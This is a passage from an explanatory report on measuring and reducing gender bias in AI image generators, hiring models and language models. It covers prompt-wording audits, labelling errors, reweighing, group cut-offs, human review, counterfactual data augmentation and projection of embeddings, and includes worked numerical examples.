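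Adjectives in the prompt also affect how often image generators show women. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) published their hypotheses and methods before making 1,344 pictures in two rounds in spring 2025. In part of the study, they requested a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed women, and each percentage is based on 64 pictures.

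| Generator | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |

Weinmann and colleagues expected the prompt "person" to produce more men than women, and expected more women when they added "warm". Neither prediction held. Only their prediction about "competent" did, and that effect was large. They suggest that developers' attempts to correct bias may be why the images showed more women than men, but they did not test this.

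A single figure is a poor measure of gender bias in an image generator, because the gender balance can change with the subject of the picture. Stable Diffusion XL showed women in 88% of its pictures of a person but in none of its pictures of a competent person, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* found men in 81% of the model's pictures of people at work.

Vandewiele and colleagues varied the word before "portrait". These are some of their results, as the percentage of pictures that showed men:

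| Model and job | No added word | "Beautiful" | "Corporate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17% | 5% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 82% | 20% | 72% |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Beautiful" did not increase men's share for any model or job. The paper also associates "corporate" with men, but the evidence is weaker. "Corporate" greatly increased men's share among FLUX.1-dev's surgeons but cut it by 47 points among HiDream's hospital directors.

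The word "portrait" in a prompt may itself affect the gender of the people shown. In Girrbach and colleagues' audit, which asked for "a person working as" each occupation, the Flux model exaggerated men's majority in most male-dominated jobs. In the audit that used "portrait", Flux mostly produced women in three of the four hospital jobs other than nursing. The audits also differed in other ways, so testing the word's effect would require changing only that word.

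Chance can also look like sensitivity to wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that the share of men varied across five prompt wordings, with an average standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. But each wording had only 20 pictures per job, and with so few pictures, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points. Most of the differences in the two tables are too large to be explained by chance.

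### Prompts in nine languages

In many languages, job titles have a grammatical gender. The German word "Arzt" can mean a male doctor or a doctor in general, so a picture of a man may be a correct reading of the prompt. An auditor who translates "doctor" as "Arzt" and counts the men in the images can't tell whether they result from the grammar or from a stereotype.

In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Friedrich and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate the two. It has 3,630 prompts based on 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. Five of its nine languages have gendered nouns (Arabic, German, Spanish, French and Italian), two have gendered pronouns only (English and Japanese), and two have no grammatical gender (Korean and Chinese). Some prompts use the ordinary name of a job. Others use neutral descriptions such as "a person working as a doctor",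 explicitly feminine forms or, in German, the "gender star", a spelling such as "Ärzt*innen" meant to include everyone.

*Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) found the strongest bias when prompts used ordinary job names in the masculine form. Neutral descriptions and the gender star reduced the bias only slightly, and neutral wording also made the images match the prompts less well. Explicitly feminine forms produced images of almost only women.

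Grammar also did not predict which languages would show the most bias. Switching from French to Spanish increased it substantially, although both languages mark gender in job names in the same way. A company that offers a generator in several languages therefore has to test it in each language.

### Pose, age, clothing and setting

Counting the women and men in generated images does not measure bias when the user specifies the gender. If someone asks for a woman firefighter and gets one, any remaining bias is in what she is doing and how she looks. This kind of bias matters most to people who judge pictures by whether they present women and men as equals.

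*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured gender bias in image generators using pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise and used the same prompt, except that one asked for a man and the other for a woman. The researchers made 50 pairs for each of 20 jobs with each of four open models. Another AI model, instructed not to infer gender, described every person's activity, gaze, clothing and surroundings. The researchers used these descriptions to choose a list of features before comparing women with men, so the size of the gaps could not influence their choice.

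They then separated the effect of the job from the way a model portrays women and men in general:

job-specific gap = (women's rate − men's rate with the job named) − (women's rate − men's rate with no job named)

Suppose 40% of the women and 75% of the men in the generated images hold a tool when the prompt asks for a chef, compared with 4% and 5% when it names no job. The difference between women and men is −35 percentage points with the chef prompt and −1 without it, so the job-specific gap is −35 − (−1) = −34 points. Nearly all of the difference appears only when the prompt mentions a chef.

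Chakraborty and colleagues found this pattern for posture and activity. In all four models, men were more often doing the work or looking down at it, while women were more often idle or posing. Men were also more likely to have the tools of the job, such as a hose or a gavel. The gap tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, and this relationship was statistically significant in three of the four models. Bare shoulders followed the opposite pattern. They were much more common on women in plain portraits, but the difference vanished when both people were shown in work clothes for a job.

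The setting could change too. A prompt for a man working as a hairdresser might produce a picture set in a barbershop. A list of features drawn up in advance could easily have missed this change.

Age was the most consistent difference between the women and men pictured. Women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. Software estimated the ages, so the gap would be exaggerated if the software tended to underestimate women's ages. But that error alone would not explain why the gap was wider in better-paid jobs in three of the models.

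The general pattern was similar across the models, but the jobs that showed it most strongly differed. Correlations between the models' rankings of the jobs ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, so results for one model poorly predict results for another. The AI model that wrote the descriptions could have recognised gender and relied on stereotypes despite its instructions. The researchers reduced this risk by using separate software to measure body position and detect objects.

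Weinmann and colleagues found subtler differences in 768 portraits of "a man" or "a woman". Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Women tilted their heads more (7.7 degrees against 5.6) and smiled more broadly. Earlier research links these cues to lower status. But none of the differences appeared in every generator. For example, almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's portraits, and women's and men's faces were equally prominent in Stable Diffusion's.

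*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, for bias towards attractive faces. US adults rated faces from 23 of them and found each generator's faces more attractive on average than photographs of real people, for both women and men. By automated measures, 37% of the faces from prompts for women scored above the median professional fashion model, compared with 23% of all generated faces. But the measures gave conflicting results on whether women or men scored higher overall, so the study provides stronger evidence of a beauty standard for everyone than of a higher one for women.

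### Errors in labelling gender

When an audit uses software to label gender, the software's errors can create the bias that the audit reports. The best-known warning is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. As Balestri recounts, the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The companies later reduced these gaps substantially, but an auditor still has to test any classifier on the kind of picture it will label.

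Suppose a generator makes 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and the software labels all the men correctly but labels 30% of the women as men. It will count 35 women. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women, about 26% to 45%, reflects sampling error but not labelling errors, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the generator shows too few women.

If people check a sample of each group by hand, the auditor can correct the count:

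true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of women the software labels as women, and f is the share of men it labels as women. In the example, (0.35 − 0) / (0.7 − 0) = 0.5. The correction's accuracy depends on the hand-checked sample, which should include people with different skin tones and jobs.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* relied on a program called DeepFace. One of the paper's authors checked 50 of the pictures and found that DeepFace was correct on 48 of them, but with so few pictures, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. That uncertainty matters little for engineers, 96% or 97% of whom were men, but much more for jobs split almost evenly between men and women.

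Clothing and surroundings can mislead a classifier too. If it labels someone as a man because they are wearing overalls, it will confirm the stereotype that the audit is meant to test. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each person out of the picture before labelling, which removed most of the background but not the clothes. Their labeller was right about 228 of 229 people in a separate test set.

Manual labels avoid the software's errors, but people also rely on stereotyped cues. In Weinmann and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled a fifth of the pictures and agreed on every one. This shows that they read the cues the same way, which is enough for measuring perceived gender but gives no information about people who fit neither label.

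When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to their labeller's options, the labeller chose it for only 332 of about 5.7 million people. This count does not establish how many non-binary people the pictures show, because gender identity isn't visible and the labeller may have learned to use only two categories. A better test would be to ask an image generator for a non-binary engineer, then ask non-binary people whether the results are respectful and varied.

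Auditors should also report how many people they could not label. If 100 pictures contain 12 women, 78 men and 10 people of unclear gender, women's share could be anywhere from 12% to 22%. Leaving out the unclear cases would give a single figure of 13% and hide that uncertainty.

### Whether the pictures change what viewers believe

Researchers have some evidence that generated pictures influence viewers, but little of it isolates gender. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed some participants Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men and 11% white women, and showed others abstract patterns. In each trial of the judgement task, participants saw six real faces, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups. Weinmann and colleagues cite the research as evidence that biased AI systems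 amplify bias in people's judgements.

The comparison with abstract patterns can show the effect of seeing these pictures rather than images without people, but not what effect a more balanced set would have had. The pictures favoured white people as well as men, which makes it harder to attribute a change to gender alone.

Alvero and colleagues tested a different effect in a preregistered experiment with 570 US adults, who rated applicants for a customer-service job. Each person rated eight profiles with real faces, retouched versions of those faces, or AI-generated faces chosen for attractiveness. Everyone also rated the same 12 other candidates, who were shown with photographs of real people and mixed in with the eight profiles. People who had seen the AI faces would have interviewed 72.5% of these 12 candidates, versus 77.4% for people who had seen only real faces. They also rated the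 candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

This shows that generated pictures can harm people who don't appear in them, including in hiring decisions. But the experiment was about attractiveness, used unusually attractive faces and lasted one session. To test gender stereotypes directly, researchers could show one group pictures of mostly male engineers and another group an even mix of men and women, keeping age, race and attractiveness the same. Weeks later, they could ask both groups who they think is suited to engineering.

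## Reducing gender bias in a hiring tool's data, decisions and use

An employer or vendor that finds gender bias in a scoring model can act before, during or after training. It can hide gender from the model, rebalance the records the model learns from, change the goal of training, pick a different model, move the cut-off score or have people review the results. Any of these can appear to work while leaving the bias in place, so each needs its own test.

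### Removing names and pronouns

The simplest measure is to delete names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" before a model or recruiter reads an application. It is cheap, and public-sector recruiters already do it routinely, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). However, a paired-résumé test in which the name is the only cue then can't show whether any bias remains, because the two versions become identical and the tool is certain to pass.

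In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from biographies. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence, which stated the occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They did this with and without the names and gendered words, and compared the true positive rates for women and men in each occupation.

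With the gender cues left in, the simplest model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but their share of the surgeons whom the model recognised was lower:

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used this model to find surgeons would start with a group even more male than the surgeons in the biographies. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the model was at recognising women in that occupation compared with men (correlation 0.85).

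Deleting the cues narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, which is a good argument for doing it. But the correlation fell only to 0.74, and large gaps remained in some occupations. The models could still partly infer gender, in part by using words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, where guessing would be right half the time, two models identified gender from the stripped text 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. Biographies are not job applications, but the labels were people's stated occupations, so recruiters' prejudice can't explain the gaps.

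Deleting more of the words that reveal gender helps only up to a point. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, took 709,000 résumés from IT firms and removed the words that best predicted gender. This eliminated much of the information about gender, but after a certain point the screening model's performance got worse. Gender is also hard to remove from AI-written résumés. In *Automating inequality?*, a program could identify gender in 81% of the anonymised ones, and Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found that gender could still be recovered from German résumés after neutralising gendered job titles.

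Hobbies and activities are easier to remove, and an employer loses little by leaving hobbies out. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, making 4,000 versions. One model's score for identifying gender, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when it saw only the languages. It rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. When 18 models scored the résumés, versions with male-associated details ranked higher than those with female-associated details in all four ethnic groups. The details were deliberately stereotyped, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries, so real résumés probably reveal less.

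Gendered wording is harder to deal with than names and pronouns. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied the name and pronouns separately from descriptions coded as male or female. The male-coded descriptions raised the models' estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, whereas a man's name and pronouns did so in only four. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so removing them would have closed only part of it.

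To check for proxies for gender, an auditor can train a separate program to predict gender from the anonymised applications, using equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. If its accuracy is well above 50%, the scoring model could infer gender too, but this doesn't show that it does or that women lose out. So the auditor also has to compare women's and men's selection rates, and hiding gender can make that harder. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to prevent recruiters from considering it. Kaya and Bogers (2026) later examined the site for gender bias in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* and had to infer many users' gender from their first names.

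### Reweighing past records

A model that isn't given gender can still learn gender bias from biased decisions. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a model on US census data to predict who had a high income. With the sex column included, the model's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Without the column, the gap was 16.7 points. In Dutch census data, removing the column reduced the gap from 35 points to 18.

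Their method of reweighing changes how much each past record counts in training. The weight for each combination of gender and outcome is

weight = (share of that gender × share with that outcome) / share with both

The numerator is how common the combination would be if gender and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 applicants. It hired 210 of 700 men (30%) and 45 of 300 women (15%), or 25.5% of everyone. For hired women, the weight is 0.3 × 0.255 / 0.045 = 1.70. The other weights follow in the same way:

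| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 210 | 0.85 | 178.5 |
| Rejected men | 490 | 1.06 | 521.5 |
| Hired women | 45 | 1.70 | 76.5 |
| Rejected women | 255 | 0.88 | 223.5 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 178.5 / 700 = 25.5% for men and 76.5 / 300 = 25.5% for women. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as one about a hired man.

Reweighing leaves every record's label unchanged, and the finished model doesn't need an applicant's gender as an input. Kamiran and Calders also tried related methods, such as changing the labels of borderline cases, or resampling the data by duplicating some records and dropping others. One version of resampling cut the gap in a model of the US census data from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing gave reasonable results but worked less well than changing labels.

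The method assumes that the whole 15-point difference in past hiring was unjustified, in line with the "we're all equal" worldview. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that a legitimate factor can explain part of a gap, and suggest extending the method to allow for this. For example, an employer could calculate the weights separately for each group of applicants with similar qualifications.

Even if the assumption is right, reweighing only gives the 45 hired women more influence. It doesn't identify which of the 255 rejected women should have been hired. If recruiters had hired only women with unbroken careers, a model trained on the reweighted data would favor more women like them, and women with career breaks would gain little.

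Equal rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions, because the model still relies on features that differ between women and men. The first test is to run the model on unweighted records of recent applicants and compare women's and men's selection rates for each job. The second is to give a work test to a random sample of rejected applicants and have people grade it without seeing names. If the rejected women do better than the rejected men, the model is still undervaluing women.

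### Changing the goal of training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training also limits the gap between women and men, often by adding a penalty:

total cost = error rate + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose model A has an error rate of 14% and a gap of 16 percentage points, while model B has an error rate of 16% and a gap of 3 points. Training selects the model with the lower sum of the error rate and λ times the gap. If λ is 0.1, the sum is 15.6 for A and 16.3 for B, so training selects A. If λ is 0.2, the sums are 17.2 and 16.6, so it selects B.

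Unlike reweighing, a constraint built into training lets the developer target the model's decisions directly and choose which gap to limit, such as the one in selection rates or in true positive rates. But the developer has to alter the training method, which an employer that buys a finished model can't do. The extra work also had no clear benefit in Kamiran and Calders' experiments, in which their changes to the data performed about as well as decision trees with a built-in constraint and better than another specialised method.

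A model without access to gender might meet a constraint on selection rates by giving extra credit for a psychology degree, because more women than men have one. This would raise women's selection rate, but it wouldn't help a female engineer with the same background as her male colleagues, and it would reward men with psychology degrees for something the job doesn't need. A paired-résumé test could expose this by swapping such features instead of names.

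The constraint may also hold only for the training data, so the developer has to measure the gap again on new applicants. The developer also has to check each group's rate to see whether the gap narrowed only because the better-off group's rate fell.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can often reduce a gap without giving up measured accuracy, because many different models fit the same data about equally well. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 15 of each are qualified. Two models each select 30 people:

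| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 20, of whom 12 are qualified | 16, of whom 10 are qualified |
| Women selected | 10, of whom 8 are qualified | 14, of whom 10 are qualified |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Both models find 20 of the 30 qualified applicants and make 20 mistakes, but B treats women and men far more equally. An employer with no reason to prefer A should use B.

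*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative to a model almost always exists, unless the model is already as accurate as possible or the company happened to choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Developers can usually find a model that is less discriminatory than their first with only some effort, though finding the least discriminatory one is hard. They can train many models with different settings, keep those that are about equally accurate and choose the one with the smallest gap.

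Searching for a less discriminatory model also has a legal purpose, because a claimant under Title VII can win by showing that an employer refused to adopt one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such models during development, though federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. The chosen model applies the same rule to everyone, unlike separate cut-offs for men and women.

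The main statistical risk is mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a vendor builds 50 models that all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and chance typically moves each measured gap by 2 points in either direction. If those errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about half a point. The vendor will believe that this model is nearly neutral, although it is no better than the others. In practice, models tested on the same applicants tend to share errors, so the smallest measured gap understates the true gap by less. To check the chosen model, the vendor would need to test it on applicants that it did not use to train the models or choose between them.

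Whether two models count as equally accurate also depends on the labels. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that developers compare models on their own labelled data. If biased recruiters produced those labels, a model that is fairer to women may look less accurate than it is. Comparing the models against later job performance would reduce this problem.

### Different cut-offs for women and men

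An employer can change a model's results most directly by keeping its scores and using a different cut-off for each group. If 30% of men and 15% of women score at least 70, the employer could lower the cut-off for women to 64 and raise it for men until the rates match. This works on a finished product, takes effect immediately and can meet a chosen target almost exactly. If the employer has reliable labels, it can also aim for equal true positive rates or something closer to equalised odds.

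Kamiran and Calders calculated the cost in accuracy. Suppose a model perfectly reproduces the 1,000 past decisions in the reweighing example, selecting 210 men and 45 women. To equalise the rates without selecting more people in total, the employer has to reject about 32 of those men and accept about 32 more women. In general, for a perfect model,

loss of accuracy = 2 × women's share × men's share × reduction in the gap

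In this example, accuracy falls by 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 15 = 6.3 percentage points. With a real model's scores, the first adjustments reduce accuracy less, and later ones reduce it more as the employer changes decisions in clearer cases. Accuracy here means agreement with past decisions, so if recruiters undervalued women, some of the apparent loss comes from correcting that bias.

The legal objection to separate cut-offs for women and men is that they treat individuals differently because of their gender. A woman who scores 65 can pass while a man who scores 69 fails. Title VII's ban on altering employment test results by sex is a major obstacle in the United States, and the EU's limits on automatic preferences make the practice risky there too. Kamiran and Calders rejected group cut-offs in their own work, partly because an employer could be liable for reverse discrimination and partly because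 they thought it contradictory to use gender to make decisions independent of gender. The method also doesn't cover applicants who are neither women nor men or who don't state their gender.

Separate cut-offs correct an error if the model underrates women, but otherwise give women an unearned advantage. An employer can check by comparing the job performance of past hires, using women who scored just above 64 and men who scored just above 70. If they perform equally well, the model was underrating women by about six points. If the women perform worse, the lower cut-off is a preference, and the employer would have to defend it as positive action. Few employers hire enough people near the cut-offs to make this comparison reliable.

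### Human review

Employers often rely on a recruiter to catch the model's mistakes. A recruiter can notice relevant facts that the model doesn't use, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. But this review only helps if the recruiter doesn't simply accept the model's output.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 US adults recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded the trial if a participant picked him. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral or biased to different degrees.

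Across 1,526 trials, participants showed no significant racial preference without AI advice or with neutral advice, but they followed biased advice. For high-status jobs, the probability that a participant favoured white candidates was 49% without AI, 75% with moderately biased advice and 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

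The experiment tested only race among male candidates, so it doesn't show how far people would follow advice biased against women. Recruiters might be quicker to notice a shortlist without women, or they might find it unremarkable for an engineering job. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the time limit and evenly matched candidates gave them few reasons to go against the advice.

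Evidence on what reduces this reliance is weak. Participants who took an implicit association test before choosing candidates tended to make less stereotyped choices, by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Hiring experience and knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

Kaya and Bogers provide evidence on gender from real recruiters. At Jobindex, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and invite suitable people to consider a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates suggested by AI, which they can use or skip. Names, photos and gender are hidden. The study covered 58,765 vacancies and compared the share of available women who reached each stage with the share of available men:

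| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in ways that affect the ratio. A better comparison is within the vacancies where they used it, where the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Recruiters chose a somewhat more balanced group from the AI's list (0.79), then found a still more balanced one through their own searches (0.88).

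These ratios don't measure discrimination directly, because they compare everyone in the database, whether or not they were suited to the job. For example, many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters were fair. The records also don't show who was hired. But in 74 of the 87 job categories, recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women with CVs in that category than of the men, so human review didn't remove the gap.

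The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the recruiters at Jobindex, unlike the participants in the experiment, could look for candidates the AI had not suggested. They typically viewed 84 CVs per vacancy. The ratio rose at each stage that demanded closer attention, from seeing a summary to opening a CV to contacting the person. Employers who want reviewers to correct a model should give them time and access to the people it rejected, because a reviewer who sees only the top ten candidates can't select a woman ranked eleventh.

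Having a language model explain each score is less promising. Tan and colleagues found that asking models for a short rationale slightly increased the average disparity between groups, but the effect varied by model, and rationales didn't reliably increase or reduce the disparity.

An employer can test its review process by hiding the model's score from recruiters for a random half of applications. If the impact ratio for women in the recruiters' decisions matches the model's when they see the score but is much higher when they don't, the recruiters are following the model's bias. If the ratio is low in both halves, the recruiters have a bias of their own, and fixing the model won't be enough.

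## Changing a language model to reduce its gender bias

How someone can reduce a language model's gender bias depends on their access to the model. Its developer can change the training text or the post-training. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can edit how the model represents gender. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, without a copy of its weights, can change only the prompt.

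### Swapping genders in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a second copy of each training sentence with the genders reversed:

- The nurse finished her shift and phoned her husband.
- The nurse finished his shift and phoned his wife.

If "nurse" appears with female words in 90 training sentences and with male words in 10, adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped brings both counts to 100. The training data then no longer gives the model a statistical reason to predict "she" rather than "he" after "nurse". When Zhao and colleagues combined this method with adjusted word embeddings, they removed the bias that their WinoBias sentences had revealed, with little loss of accuracy on standard tests.

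A program that swaps words mechanically also spoils some sentences:

| Original | Swapped copy | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| She gave birth to twins. | He gave birth to twins. | Rarely true |
| Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1971. | Swiss men gained the federal vote in 1971. | False |
| Marie Curie shared the prize with her husband. | Marie Curie shared the prize with his wife. | Wrong gender for a real person |
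| The manager thanked her. | The manager thanked his. | "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him" |

A developer can exempt words such as "pregnant" and the names of real people, but every exemption keeps some of the original imbalance. The method also aims for an even gender split in every job, and it leaves out "they" unless the developer adds a third copy of the text. Because it requires new training, it is more practical for the smaller collections of text that developers use after the main training.

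*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models (training them further) towards either an equal split or the real-world distribution. BERT-base, a small model, averaged 0.82 on a set of language tests before fine-tuning and after either version of it.

### Post-training on preferred answers

Both main steps of post-training can discourage bias. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, such as a reference letter that describes a woman's achievements as fully as a man's, and preference training uses comparisons between answers. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, usually reduced bias more than supervised fine-tuning. This may be because preference training shows the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. Neither method had much effect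 on scores on tests of reading, reasoning and truthfulness.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of how users' names affect replies, provides the clearest evidence from a company. Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. For the question "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about the ratio of adults to infants and Anthony an answer about chromosomes in genetic algorithms. The final version gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

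On selected tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the final models. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were stereotyped. Its gender ratings correlated closely with people's (0.86), but outsiders can't repeat the test because it used private conversations.

Newer company documents report how finished models perform. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias, and OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 includes a first-person fairness evaluation. A score for a finished model can't show which training step produced the result. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends that companies study how their development choices affect fairness, or release enough information for outside researchers to do so.

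### Whether post-training made models favour women

The lack of information about training makes it hard to explain why many newer models favour women in hiring tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, across six models and three tasks. It suggests that post-training may have overcorrected, and that comparing a model with its earlier version could test this.

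*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten open models that had only learned to predict text with counterparts that had also gone through post-training. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 US occupations. Post-training increased the preference for women by 396%, making it about five times as large. Across all 20 post-trained models in the study, women had about 13% higher odds of being selected than otherwise identical men.

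This is good evidence that post-training contributed to the shift, but it doesn't show that developers trained the models to prefer women. The weight that models gave to qualifications also became 3.35 to 4.52 times as large, because the earlier versions had responded to almost nothing in the résumés. If gender's weight became 4.96 times as large, it gained only about 10% to 48% relative to qualifications. Much of the increase in gender's weight may have come from models becoming more responsive to résumés in general.

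*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* follows one small open model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of post-training. The prompts gave a person's job and education but not their gender. The odds that the model wrote about a woman rose at each stage. They were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as before post-training, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewarded correct answers to tasks software can check.

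Only the first increase is clear, because the margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily. The original model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of that increase. The fine-tuning data don't explain the increase, because female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the jobs referred to men.

The shift towards women left occupational stereotypes in place. If the original model wrote about women in 30% of its stories for one job and 2% for another, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to 57% and 6%. Stories about the second job would still be almost entirely about men.

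Researchers could learn more by adding a known amount of bias to the preferences and measuring how much the model picks up. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) sets up such an experiment with 200 hiring cases, each presented with a woman's and a man's name. The experiment raises the share of preferences that match a stereotype from just over half to 100%.

### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

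Someone with access to a model's embeddings can edit them without training the model again. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in the embeddings that represents gender. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral:

new v = v − (v·g)g

Here v is a word's embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers in v and g and adding the results gives v·g, which measures how far the word lies along the gender direction.

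In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers and g is (0.6, 0.8). The embedding v for "nurse" is (2, 1), so v·g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the new embedding is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

| Word | Before | v·g | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Receptionist | (2.1, 0.3) | 1.5 | (1.2, −0.9) |
| Engineer | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Mechanic | (−2.1, −0.3) | −1.5 | (−1.2, 0.9) |

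After the edit, v·g (the dot product of a word's vector and the gender direction) is zero for every word except those such as "grandmother", which Bolukbasi and colleagues left unchanged because gender is part of their meaning. They also asked people to judge analogies generated from the embeddings before and after the edit. The share judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%.

But the method doesn't remove all the bias. In the table, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so a program could still sort the words into the same two groups. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with real embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men, and had a program divide them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original associations for 99.9% of the words before the edit and 92.5%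 afterwards. An embedding association test that relies on the gender direction would miss most of this remaining bias.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the edit. Each round trains a linear classifier, a program that predicts gender from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, then removes the direction the classifier used. The rounds stop when a new classifier can't do better than guessing. In the two-number example, the second round would remove the direction (0.8, −0.6) and turn every word into (0, 0), erasing the information about jobs as well as gender. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and lose much less, but each round can still delete useful information.

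A later method, LEACE, changes the embeddings in one step, and as little as possible, so that the average embedding is the same for both genders. This guarantees that no linear classifier can use the embeddings to predict gender, though a nonlinear one may still be able to.

### Editing a chatbot's activations

These methods mainly suit models that summarise a text as one list of numbers. A chatbot instead computes new lists, called activations, for every word or part of a word at each of its many layers. Karvonen and Marks adapted these methods to chatbots and tested them on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

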